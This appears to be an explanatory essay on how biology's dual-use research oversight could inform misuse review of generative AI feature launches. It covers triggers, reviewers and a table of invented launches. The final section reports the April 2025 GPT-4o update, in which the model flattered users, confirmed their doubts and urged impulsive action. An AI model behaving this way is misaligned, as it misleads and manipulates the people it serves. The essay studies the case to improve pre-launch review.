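# Reviewing AI features for misuse before release: what biology's dual-use oversight offers

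## Dual-use review in biology and the launch of an AI feature

Dual-use research has a good purpose, but someone else could use it to cause harm. Biologists have had formal rules for it since the 2000s, and the United States has the fullest set. Before a sensitive project gets public money, reviewers ask whether the work could, for example, help someone start an outbreak or make a vaccine ineffective. They also ask whether it should go ahead, and with what precautions.

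Companies that build generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, face a similar decision whenever they release a new feature. An image editor that restores damaged family portraits can also produce a fake nude of a classmate, and a voice tool for people who have lost their speech can also impersonate a daughter asking for money. Nobody built these products for those uses, but a competent reviewer could have predicted both. What biology's procedure was designed to catch determines how much it can help a company make that decision, or help an outsider judge whether the company took it seriously.

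### Two meanings of "dual use"

In US export regulations, a dual-use item is one with both civil applications and military or terrorist ones. To decide who may have an item, such as a machine tool or a chemical, an official considers the item, the buyer and the destination, then grants or refuses a licence.

The other meaning, which applies here, concerns beneficial work that anyone, soldier or civilian, could misuse. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) presents both meanings together because the literature uses the same term for both. Biologists call the serious cases dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could, with little change, misapply to cause serious harm.

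The idea goes back to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, better known as the Fink report after its committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. Grinbaum and Adomaitis credit the report with its most commonly accepted definition, which covers research that, given what was known at the time, could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misuse in ways that endanger public health, agriculture, wildlife, the environment or national security. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on such research, adopted the definition in 2007.

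The word "reasonably" sets the standard at what an informed person could have expected at the time, which rules out both hindsight and far-fetched speculation. "Directly" excludes findings that would need years of further work before they could hurt anyone. Without these limits, the term would cover nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of kitchen knives, which are involved in at least half of knife crimes although nobody holds the manufacturers responsible. They suggest reserving "dual use" for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm.

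The knife is a weaker comparison for most AI products than it looks. A knife maker has no part in the stabbing. A company that runs an image editor on its own servers carries out every edit itself, and it can refuse one. (This does not hold for models that people download and run on their own machines.)

### US policy since 2012

Two sets of influenza experiments shaped the rules. In 2005 a team published its reconstruction of the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. According to Grinbaum and Adomaitis, the team gave historical curiosity as a motive and added the public-health purpose only in a late revision of the paper. Some years later, researchers studying how a bird flu virus might cause a pandemic produced a version that could spread through the air among mammals. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed kind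 makes a pathogen more dangerous. Critics doubted that the knowledge was worth the risk, and the government froze federal funding for some of these projects until 2017.

The policies came in this order:

- 2012: The first federal DURC policy told funding agencies to look for such research among the projects they paid for.
- 2014: A companion policy gave universities and other research institutions their own duty to review.
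- 2017: Guidance on "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight", or P3CO, sent proposals likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens to an extra federal review.
- 2024: The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a single policy to supersede all three.
- May 2025: President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 policy and told agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research".
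- July 2026: The government issued the replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The executive order came out the day before. It allowed 120 days for a replacement policy, which took more than fourteen months.

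Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes that successor as relying less on a limited list of regulated pathogens and more on the potential consequences of the research. The policy defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes and ends federal funding for it. Research that might produce one of those outcomes can still receive federal funding if a review concludes that it does not meet that definition.

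The 2026 policy has formally replaced all its predecessors, but the part clearly in effect is a pause on research. In June 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it was terminating or suspending work under the executive order. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued the same day as the new policy, keeps the flagged projects on hold until agencies have issued their guidance and a new national review body exists. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that this affects 40 projects, about half of them connected with tuberculosis. In the same article Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, warned that the policy could be too loose or too strict, because so much about its application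 is uncertain.

The deadlines for ending that uncertainty have started to pass. The policy is dated July 20, 2026, which made the review body due by October 18 and guidance for research institutions due by November 17. Another passage of the U.S. Government text, however, gives agencies 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to issue their own guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, still had the policy on its watchlist of future changes, with the flagged research paused and institutions advised to keep watching for guidance. An AI company looking for a working American procedure to copy in mid-November 2026 would have found two decades of designs for one and a pause on the flagged research.

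The steps of review have stayed roughly the same from one policy to the next. First, the researcher judges whether the proposed work falls under the rules and, under the 2026 policy, attests to the answer in writing. If the work might qualify, the researcher and a committee at their institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the proposal goes to a funding agency. The agency checks the researcher's answer and looks for cases that the researcher and the institution missed. If it is considering the project for funding, it asks for a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk, and passes both to the national body. That body makes a recommendation, and the agency decides. After funding begins, the institution's committee reviews the plan at least once a year. NIH had planned a similar route under the 2024 policy, from researcher to institutional committee to NIH.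 Both versions depend heavily on the first step, in which the person who wants to do the work judges whether the rules might apply to it.

### What a feature adds to a model

None of these policies covers AI products. The 2026 text does not even prohibit purely computational biology, including the development of models and software, unless it involves foreign countries, institutions or people "of concern". Anyone who applies dual-use review to AI therefore has to decide what to review instead of a research project.

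One candidate is the model, the trained network that turns an input into an output. Grinbaum and Adomaitis choose it, arguing that research on powerful generative AI belongs under DURC and that the potential for misuse is always present in the model itself, even when the user is unaware of it. This is right about capability, but it is a poor guide to what will happen after a launch, because most people use a model only as part of a feature. A feature is a model plus everything the company has put around it: the kinds of input it accepts, the filters, the default settings, the price, and the audience. A feature launch makes a new or changed AI function available to users, and the model underneath may be new or may have been in use for a year.

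If a company lets users upload and edit photographs with a model that draws pictures from written descriptions, they can use it on real people who never agreed to it, and fake nudes and false evidence become likely misuses. If the company also puts a sharing button under the result, inside a social network where the person's friends and colleagues have accounts, the picture can reach them within seconds of being made. Voice input changes a chatbot in a comparable way, because children too young to type can then use it and users can feed it the speech of other people in the room. A speech generator that copies any voice from a recording is considerably more useful to a fraudster than one that offers a few licensed voices. The way a model is deployed can also reduce the risk. A bank that uses a language model only to sort incoming letters exposes very little of what the model can do.

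Grinbaum and Adomaitis themselves offer some support for this. They point out that calling someone a dog is an insult only in some circumstances. They describe the risks of language models as highly contextual, and much of that context comes from the feature.

Testing a model does not settle whether a feature built on it is safe. If the testers only typed requests into a text box, their results are weak evidence of how the feature handles uploaded photographs. Changes that matter for safety, such as dropping a paywall, admitting teenagers or loosening a filter after complaints that it blocks too much, can also look trivial to the engineers who make them. The U.S. Government policy covers a similar situation in biology. Researchers whose project has passed national review should still halt and report if the work or its context changes in a way that raises the risk. An equivalent rule for software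 would treat removing a paywall as a possible reason to reopen the review, even if the model had not changed.

### Where a launch differs from a grant

A biology committee reviews a plan for work that a small, trained team proposes to do in a known laboratory. A company reviewing an AI feature before launch can try the product itself, which ought to make misuse easier to find, but the product then goes to anyone with an account. If the review misses a risk, the company can withdraw the feature within hours, whereas a published finding stays public. The company still cannot recall the pictures that people have already made and shared.

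The biological rules depend on public funding for their force. The 2026 policy binds researchers and institutions that take federal funds. Institutions that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, and the policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation. According to Reason (2025), an American magazine, only Congress could establish independent public oversight outside the department that funds the research. The biological system is therefore weakest where funding is private, as it is for most AI features. A company that pays for its own launch has no grant to lose, so any outside pressure to review must come from another source, such as a law or a large customer.

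Time is a more obvious obstacle. The national body should finish within 90 calendar days where practicable, or 30 for an expedited case, and the institution's own work takes additional time. Applicants for research grants expect to wait months anyway, but a software team may release changes every few days, so its product would go through several versions during a 90-day review. This is a good reason not to give every change a full review, but it matters much less for a launch the company has spent months preparing.

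The size and frequency of the harm may matter most. Federal reviewers look for research that could have "significant negative societal consequences", and one of the policy's examples is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Their review is meant to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen. By contrast, misuse of an image editor or a voice cloner can begin soon after launch and happen often, and it mostly harms one person at a time. A single fake nude falls far below the federal threshold, so a company that copied the threshold would approve most of the launches that go on to hurt people. Grinbaum and Adomaitis's test of large-scale harm leaves open whether to add up the harm to ten thousand separate victims or judge each case alone.

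When harm is frequent, reviewers can use complaints and court cases about earlier products to judge what people are likely to do with the next one. A biosecurity committee, by contrast, has to estimate the chance of something with hardly any precedents. But a chatbot update that could help someone build a weapon or attack a hospital's computers is much closer to the biologists' problem, and one launch can carry both kinds of risk.

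For all these differences, the reviewers of a grant and of a launch have much the same work to get through, in roughly this order:

1. Decide whether the project or launch needs a review at all.
2. Choose the reviewers, and settle whether they can stop it.
3. Work out how people could misuse it and, where there is a product, test whether they can.
4. Record the findings and decide how much of them to publish.
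5. Weigh the expected benefits against the possible harm.
6. Choose the safeguards, and decide who gets access and how soon.
7. Make the review compulsory, and check afterwards that it took place.

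## Deciding which launches need review

A software company that gave every change a full misuse review would release very little, so it needs a review trigger, a rule that determines which projects or launches must go to reviewers. The rule can miss a dangerous launch or waste reviewers' time on a harmless one. American biosecurity officials have tried a short list of pathogens, a much longer list and no list, and each approach caused different problems.

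### A listed agent and a listed experiment

The U.S. government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) and its companion for research institutions, the U.S. government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014), used the same two-part test. A project came within scope if it involved at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins, among them Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. It also had to produce one of seven effects, or aim to, or have a reasonable prospect of doing so:

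1. making the agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity to it, or the vaccine against it
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an agent that has died out

As soon as a project involved a listed agent, the researcher had to notify the institution's review committee and say whether they thought any of the seven effects was likely. The committee confirmed that the agent was listed and made the final decision about the effects. If it judged any of them likely, it assessed the risk and decided whether the work met the full definition of DURC. Only work that met the definition needed a plan for reducing the risk, and that work could not go ahead until the funding agency approved the plan.

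This order has a merit that is easy to overlook. Whether a laboratory works with Ebola virus is a matter of fact. Whether its experiments might make the virus easier to spread is a judgement, and the person who wants to run them is badly placed to make it. Under the 2014 policy the fact alone put the project in front of other people. Under the 2026 policy the researcher's own judgement comes first. (The institution must also attest that someone has evaluated every proposal.)

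A list also leaves little room for argument. The 2014 policy exempted no quantity of botulinum toxin, so researchers could not claim that theirs was too small to matter. The U.S. government told institutions to treat the DURC label as a sign that a project might need more oversight, and said that the label generally did not mean the work should stop. A trigger works better this way, because people will answer it more honestly if a "yes" leads to a discussion rather than the end of the project.

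A list misses any danger that nobody thought of beforehand. The 15 agents included smallpox and rinderpest, which no longer circulate, but no coronavirus. The policy acknowledged that work outside its scope might also be DURC, and institutions could widen their own reviews, but federal oversight did not extend to the additions.

A list is hard to update when a new entry would also cover low-risk work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined why officials had not added the COVID-19 virus to the select agent list, a separate register of pathogens that laboratories may hold only under strict controls. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), officials feared that listing the virus would burden clinics and testing laboratories with reports and inspections in the middle of the pandemic. The law let them waive those duties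 for 60 days at most. An entry meant for a few risky experiments would have applied to everyone who handled a sample. Similarly, a company that puts "editing photographs of people" on its list will have to review every tool that crops a portrait.

### A longer list, then none

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) made the list of agents much longer. It covered every select agent, every pathogen in NIH's highest risk group and most of those in the group below. For pathogens too new to have a classification, institutions had to assess how much laboratory containment was needed, and the policy covered any that needed either of the two strictest levels. The policy also expanded the seven effects to nine. A separate trigger for the most serious work had no list of agents. It applied to any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or could do so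 after the planned changes, if the experiment was likely to bring back an extinct pathogen or to make an existing one spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity in humans.

The policy of July 2026 dropped the list. Its seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects of 2014, but they now apply to any microorganism, or part of one, that can cause death, disease or other harm in a living thing. Because that covers a large part of microbiology, the need for review depends mostly on the other half of the trigger, whether the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The U.S. Government defines these as substantial harm to one or more critical areas or systems, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Harms in several sectors can count together even if none would be enough alone. This is a useful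 precedent for AI features, whose harm usually consists of many separate injuries.

The policy describes the change as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one, without arguing for it. Critics of lists had been making the argument for about twenty years, and *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, PLOS Computational Biology) reviews it. Pannu and colleagues grant that a list sets a clear rule that people can easily follow. However, biotechnologists increasingly use parts of one organism to give new traits to another, and the name of a species is then a poor guide to what the result can do. A list can also make people feel safer than they are, so that they stop looking for new dangers. Pannu and colleagues would keep lists for controlling access to whole organisms, but judge research and AI models by what they make possible.

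Dropping the list also had a drawback, because it removed a deliberate exemption. The 2024 policy had expressly left out the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, yet about half of the projects now on hold concern that disease. This is probably because resistance to treatment is among the seven outcomes, and much tuberculosis research is about drug resistance. Some of those projects may still deserve a closer look.

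### What "reasonably anticipated" meant

The P3CO rules of 2017 used a trigger that depended on judgement. Agencies of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had to refer a proposal for extra review if it was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". The department's reviewers could look only at the proposals that agencies sent them.

By September 2022 the reviewers had received three proposals, all for influenza research and all from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most work of this kind. Two were older projects that were first funded in 2013 and then affected by the funding freeze. The reviewers cleared both to continue in 2018. So in nearly five years the trigger had produced one referral of a new project. The reviewers found that project acceptable with extra precautions,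 and NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

Agencies may have made only three referrals because there were few such proposals to find. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told the auditors that it had received no funding requests for this kind of work. But GAO found that HHS had no way of knowing whether agencies had missed any proposals, because nobody had set a standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some readers could take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. The official examples mostly repeated the definition. HHS and CDC officials agreed that the wording was open to interpretation, whereas NIH officials called it well defined and adequate. Yet NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to include a project when in doubt, which is sensible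 advice that they would probably not have needed if the rule had been clear.

P3CO's exemptions were another weakness. It did not apply to surveillance of natural pathogens or to vaccine development, regardless of what that work might produce. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023) reports that the NSABB's draft recommendations of January 2023 included removing some of these exemptions, clarifying the definitions and covering more agents. Software companies similarly tend to exempt anything a team calls a bug fix.

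A dispute at Boston University in October 2022 was partly about how to read the same trigger. Researchers there made a hybrid of the original strain of the COVID-19 virus and the Omicron variant to learn why Omicron caused milder illness than earlier strains. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice infected with it, while the original strain killed all of the mice it infected and Omicron killed none. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. But an NIAID official told the news site STAT that the team had not described these experiments in its grant applications or progress reports, and that the institute would have wanted to discuss them first. The university replied that it had no duty to disclose the experiments because federal money had paid only for tools, not for the experiments. It also said that the hybrid was less dangerous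 than the original virus.

That last answer was true when the hybrid was compared with the original strain, but false when it was compared with Omicron. P3CO covered pathogens that had been made more transmissible or virulent, which leaves open what to compare a hybrid with. A rule that requires review when risk increases needs a fixed baseline. For an AI feature, the most useful baseline is what the company's own users could do the day before launch. If a team is allowed to compare its product with the worst one already on the market, hardly any launch will seem to add risk. A competitor's product may still matter during the review, when the company weighs benefits against harm.

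The 2024 policy eventually defined a "reasonably anticipated" outcome as one that people with relevant expertise would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood". They did not have to be confident of it, but it had to be more than a remote technical possibility. The policy's effective date was May 2025, and GAO still listed its recommendation as open in March of that year. The 2026 policy defines "has the potential" in almost the same words, but its trigger covers research that "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes. It prohibits funding where there is a "substantial risk" of such an outcome, and gives no figure or example to distinguish a substantial risk from a result that could potentially occur.

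### The seven categories, translated for AI

Grinbaum and Adomaitis have already adapted the biologists' categories to generative AI. They write a counterpart for each of the seven effects in the version that the NSABB drew up in 2007. The last column below shows whether each counterpart could separate a launch that needs review from one that does not.

| Biological category | Version for generative AI | Could it sort launches? |
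|---|---|---|
| More harmful | People can use language models for disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks | Yes, if the launch adds such a use |
| Weakens immunity | Watermarks, fact-checking and detection tools lag behind the models | Yes, if the launch removes or defeats such a tool |
| Resists treatment or escapes detection | Models behave unpredictably, and developers release them with too little protection against copying | Only for models that outsiders can copy |
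| Spreads more easily | Models can disguise malicious code or language, and they write faster than people can check | Only if rewritten to cover sharing and volume |
| Reaches new hosts | Low cost widens the range of people who can misuse a model | Yes, for a price cut or a free version |
| Raises susceptibility | People rely more on AI output and trust their sources less | No, because this is a trend across society |
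| New or revived agent | Models develop unexpected abilities that lead to new kinds of harm | No, because nobody knows before testing |

The problem is mostly in the wording. Every biological category begins with a verb of change, such as "enhances", "disrupts", "confers" or "alters", so a committee can compare the pathogen before the experiment with the pathogen expected afterwards. Most of the AI versions describe language models in general, so they apply equally to a spelling corrector and a voice cloner. The row on new hosts works best because cost can change from one day to the next. But the biological version concerns a pathogen's victims, while the AI version concerns the people who might do the harm. A company needs to consider both groups, since opening a chatbot to teenagers changes who can get hurt as well as who can misuse it.

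Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude from the table that research on language models and generative AI can count as DURC. The label is useless as a trigger for reviewing features, because if everything qualifies, somebody still has to decide which launches to examine closely. It is more workable for the models themselves, because a company that trains two large models a year can test both thoroughly. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also have a different purpose for the label, which they say would not prohibit anything and which they value partly as a political signal that the technology matters. They acknowledge that the original categories were of little use to working biologists, because guidelines told them to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios across fourteen kinds of possible damage.

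Specialists in biological AI have instead tried to keep the trigger narrow. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) sort the data used to train biological models into five levels by what a model could learn from them. The lowest level holds the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest holds data that could teach a model how to make a virus with pandemic potential spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than its known natural forms. They would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, which avoids the difficulty officials had with the COVID-19 virus. They present the levels as hypotheses that still need testing, and note that some models, without the kinds of data they consider most dangerous, already predict how well a virus will thrive.

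Pannu and colleagues apply the same thinking to the models by matching each category of the 2024 policy with an AI capability, such as designing viral variants that evade immunity. When they wrote, that was the only one of their examples that had been fully achieved and confirmed. A capability can go on the list before any model has it, which is an advantage over a list of pathogens. Pannu and colleagues also want standard tests for each capability, with thresholds that developers set in advance and link to particular safeguards.

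A capability list must still include the right capabilities, but it should go out of date more slowly than a list of products or a limit on size. In 2023 a US executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if the training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations. Pannu and colleagues note that developers have since passed that threshold and that the government revoked the order in January 2025. A compute threshold is easy to check, but the amount of compute used to train an old model doesn't change when a company turns it into a new feature.

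The priorities of Pannu and colleagues are harder to apply to AI features. They want evaluators to begin with pandemics, and acknowledge that ordinary biosafety practice gives more attention to smaller, more common accidents. Most AI features need the ordinary approach, because common misuse accounts for most of their victims.

### Questions for a product team

A trigger for features can combine the two approaches. It can use factual questions, as the 2014 policy did with its list of agents, and direct them at what the launch changes, as the seven effects do. Five would cover most of the ways in which a launch can become more dangerous:

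1. Does it add or extend a capability on the company's list, such as realistic pictures of people, speech in a real person's voice, finding flaws in software, or advice on dangerous biology and chemistry?
2. Can users now apply it to real people who have not agreed to that?
3. Will it reach an audience that could not use it before, such as teenagers or speakers of another language?
4. Will it become cheaper or quicker to use, or put its results in front of more people?
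5. Does it remove or loosen a safeguard, such as a filter, an age check or a watermark?

A product manager can answer these questions without predicting what criminals will do. If any answer is yes, someone outside the team should take a first look at the launch, which may take half an hour and lead to no further review.

OpenAI's practice overlaps with parts of this list. Its Preparedness Framework applies to models, and requires sufficient safeguards before the release of any model that scores "High" for a dangerous capability. But the company also red-teams risky new product surfaces, the places where users meet a model, such as an app or voice call. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system produce harm. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* recommends it for systems that people may interact with differently than they did with earlier ones. The company's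 *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI may repeat such tests periodically, after changes to its infrastructure or application code, or when threats change. It also notes that a risk OpenAI can accept in one product may be high in another.

Those are good reasons to test, and they cover cases where a feature becomes riskier while its model stays the same. But because of the word "may", they don't automatically trigger a test. An outsider who learns that OpenAI changed a product's code and ran no new red-team exercise cannot tell whether anyone broke a rule. Someone could check a narrower promise, such as "We test again after any change that lets users upload photographs of people".

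A rule also has to apply to everything the company releases. X left its chatbot Grok out of its risk reports, and the five questions, however they were worded, would not have helped if nobody answered them for Grok. The simplest remedy is to build the questions into the release system, so that no change goes live until they are answered.

### Eight invented launches

Suppose a company has to choose between two simpler triggers. The list trigger requires a review whenever a launch adds or extends a capability named in the first question above. The outcome trigger requires one whenever the product team thinks there is more than a trivial chance that the launch will make serious harm to people easier or more common. (The EU's Digital Services Act also relies on judging outcomes, requiring very large platforms to assess new functions likely to have a "critical impact" on their risks.) The team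 is honest and reasonably careful but has no training in assessing misuse.

| Launch | Needs review? | List trigger | Outcome trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo editor can now change people's clothes | Yes | Review | Review |
| A voice tool can now copy any voice from a recording | Yes | Review | Review |
| An existing image editor becomes free and gets a sharing button | Yes | Miss | Review |
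| A chatbot for adults opens to teenagers | Yes | Miss | Review |
| An image filter becomes looser after clothing shops complain that it blocks swimwear | Yes | Miss | Miss |
| A photo editor adds red-eye correction | No | Needless review | No review |
| A reading app adds the voices of three actors, under licence | No | Needless review | No review |
| A chatbot can now translate long documents | No | No review | Needless review |

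The list trigger misses three of the five launches that need a review and calls for two needless reviews. All three misses involve a capability the company already had. The outcome trigger misses one launch and calls for one needless review. It misses the swimwear filter because the team sees the change as correcting a mistake and does not consider what else the filter was blocking. The needless review happens because a team member points out that fraudsters need translations too.

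These launches are invented, so the totals show how the triggers behave but can't be used to estimate how often they would fail in a real company. Comparing teams is more revealing, because the outcome trigger's results depend on who applies it and the list trigger's do not. An optimistic team with a deadline might say that the free image editor is the same tool as before and that teenagers already use other chatbots. The outcome trigger would then miss three launches, as many as the list trigger. A nervous team might answer "yes" whenever it could imagine any misuse. The outcome trigger would then miss nothing, but it would send all eight launches to review.

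The five questions catch all five launches that need review. The question about cost and reach catches the free editor, the one about audience catches the launch involving teenagers, and the one about safeguards catches the swimwear filter. Red-eye correction and the licensed voices also get a first look that they do not need. The extra work is worthwhile because dismissing them takes an hour in all, and one miss could mean fake nudes of real people. This holds only while the first look stays short, because teams would soon learn to answer "no" if every "yes" led to weeks of paperwork.

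A ninth launch, in which the company adjusts its chatbot to sound warmer and more encouraging, would get past all of these rules. The change adds no listed capability, serves the same users at the same price and leaves every filter in place, and the company expects it to make customers happier. OpenAI made a change of this sort in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering. A sixth question, about changes to how a chatbot behaves toward its users, would catch the next such launch, but it is the sort of question people add after something has gone wrong.

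The biological policies allow for unexpected developments by letting a project come under review after work has begun. The 2014 policy required researchers to refer a project as soon as it came within scope, even if it had started outside. Under the 2026 policy, the duty to halt and report also covers projects that never went to national review. The U.S. Government gives researchers 24 hours to notify their institution and funding agency if their work may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. A company could similarly send a feature released without review to reviewers within a day of a credible report of serious misuse, regardless of the team's answers before launch.

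## Choosing reviewers who can stop a launch

Reviewing a launch achieves little if the reviewers can only comment on it. Whoever picks them has to decide whether they may have a stake in the launch, how well they must understand the product, what they may see, what they may stop and how long they can take. These requirements conflict because the people who know a product best usually work on it, while an outsider with no stake may need weeks to learn what the engineers already know. American biosecurity policy has divided the job among several bodies whose strengths make up for one another's weaknesses.

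### Three bodies in biology

The NSABB is the oldest of them. Its voting members come from outside the government, but its office is run by NIH, which funds much of the research the board advises on. It advises on policy and, when officials ask, on particular pieces of research. It cannot refuse or halt anything. Its best-known intervention, over two bird flu papers, was a recommendation about work that was already finished. Still, its definition of DURC and its seven categories shaped the federal policies that followed. The 2026 policy gives it no part in reviewing proposals.

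That policy relies on two other bodies. Each research institution that proposes potentially dangerous work must set up an "institutional review entity", a committee of at least five people who know enough about the life sciences to judge the work and have no conflict of interest with it. The U.S. Government encourages institutions to add members of the local community and of their existing biosafety committee, but doesn't require it, so all five can work for the institution that wants the grant. The committee also writes its analysis of risks and benefits with the researcher whose project it is judging. It has no explicit power to turn a proposal down, but it could probably hold one up by refusing to finish the analysis, because the researcher cannot apply without it.

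The national body is further from the work. Its members must cover a wide range of subjects, including microbiology, clinical medicine, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics, and it must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It can ask the institution for more information, and intelligence and defence agencies can share what they know with it. It must report publicly on its recommendations every year. However, the agencies that fund the research set the body up, and officials sit on it.

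| | NSABB | Institution's committee | National review body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Outside experts, with an office run by NIH | No conflict with the project, but often the same employer | No conflicts of interest, but funding agencies create it |
| Expertise | Broad | At least five people who know the life sciences | Science, medicine, security, law enforcement and ethics |
| Information | Whatever officials refer to it | Direct contact with the researcher and the laboratory | A written assessment, answers to its questions and intelligence |
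| Power | Advice | Analysis and yearly checks | A recommendation that must come before funding |
| Speed | No general deadline | No fixed deadline | About 90 days, or 30 if expedited |

The national body comes closest to being able to stop a project, because an agency cannot fund potentially dangerous work until the body has reviewed it. But the agency makes the decision, and the policy does not specify what happens if the agency disagrees with the body's advice.

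Agency heads may request the fast route in an emergency or for national security, provided that the potential benefits of the research exceed its potential risks. This condition is a flaw because it requires an answer to nearly the same question the reviewers are there to answer. A software company could easily make the same mistake by offering a quick review for "low-risk launches" and letting the product team decide which launches those are.

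### Insiders and outsiders

NIH funds research and has also administered many of the rules for overseeing it, leaving much of the daily work to committees at the institutions it funds. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this gives too much authority to people who benefit from the research and are not objective enough about its risks. They want a neutral arbiter for data that could enable an AI model to design dangerous viruses, one that is "neither adversarial to scientists nor made up of their patrons".

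The evidence comes from the history of research oversight and does not include a measure of how often institutional committees approve projects that an outside body would have refused. Even so, the incentive to approve risky projects is clear. It is stronger in a company, which may have built its plans for the year around a launch, than in a university, which may gain a grant.

Independence does not guarantee a good review either. NIH has its own employees decide which scientists may use sensitive genetic data. Applicants, who have had little or no way to appeal, have complained of months-long waits and seemingly arbitrary decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and a way to appeal to an independent body. They also acknowledge that self-regulation protects academic freedom and reduces political interference.

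Local reviewers can look at the equipment and ask the junior researcher what happened last week. In a software company, they can open the unreleased product and read the complaints about the last version. This advantage depends on knowing the subject, and people who work nearby may not know it. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that university ethics boards regularly weigh the benefits and drawbacks of studies far outside their members' fields.

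They reject relying entirely on self-regulation. In their scheme, the researcher first classifies the data, an institutional or regional committee checks the classification by a deadline, and a national board reviews the most worrying experiments itself. A company could arrange its reviews similarly. Employees outside the product team would review most launches, and someone the company does not employ would also review the few that could do the most damage.

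### The GPT-4o update

Insiders who knew OpenAI's models well were the first to sense trouble with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains with unusual frankness why their unease did not stop the launch.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered its users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

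OpenAI had four kinds of check before a launch:

1. Offline evaluations scored a model on stored sets of tasks, covering subjects such as mathematics and coding as well as its personality.
2. Expert testers spent long periods talking to it, which staff called "vibe checks".
3. Safety evaluations looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. The most advanced models went through red teaming and tests for catastrophic risks as well.
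4. A/B tests gave the new version to a small number of users and recorded how they rated it, which answers they preferred and how they used it.

OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. None of its pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it did not come up by name in the hands-on testing. Some expert testers were more worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

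OpenAI then had to decide whether to launch the update, which had good scores and satisfied users but made a few experts uneasy. It launched, and later called this "the wrong call". The update reached users on Thursday, April 24, and Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

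This was unintended harm, not misuse. The danger OpenAI described was to ordinary customers who had come for help or conversation, and better tests for malicious use would not have found it. The case is still a test of the reviewers' power, because a reviewer who foresees misuse is often in the same position, with an informed worry but no figures to weigh against the many in favour of launching.

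Those figures can be even more misleading about misuse, because an A/B test collects opinions only from a feature's users. Someone who has just used an image editor to make a fake nude of a colleague may give it a thumbs-up, but the test doesn't include the colleague's opinion.

In OpenAI's defence, the warning was faint, and the company would release very few updates if it cancelled every one that seemed "slightly off". But it could have held this one for a week while the testers worked out what bothered them and somebody built a test for it. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process after the rollback. A temporary hold is much less disruptive than a cancellation, so reviewers will be more willing to ask for one and managers more willing to grant it.

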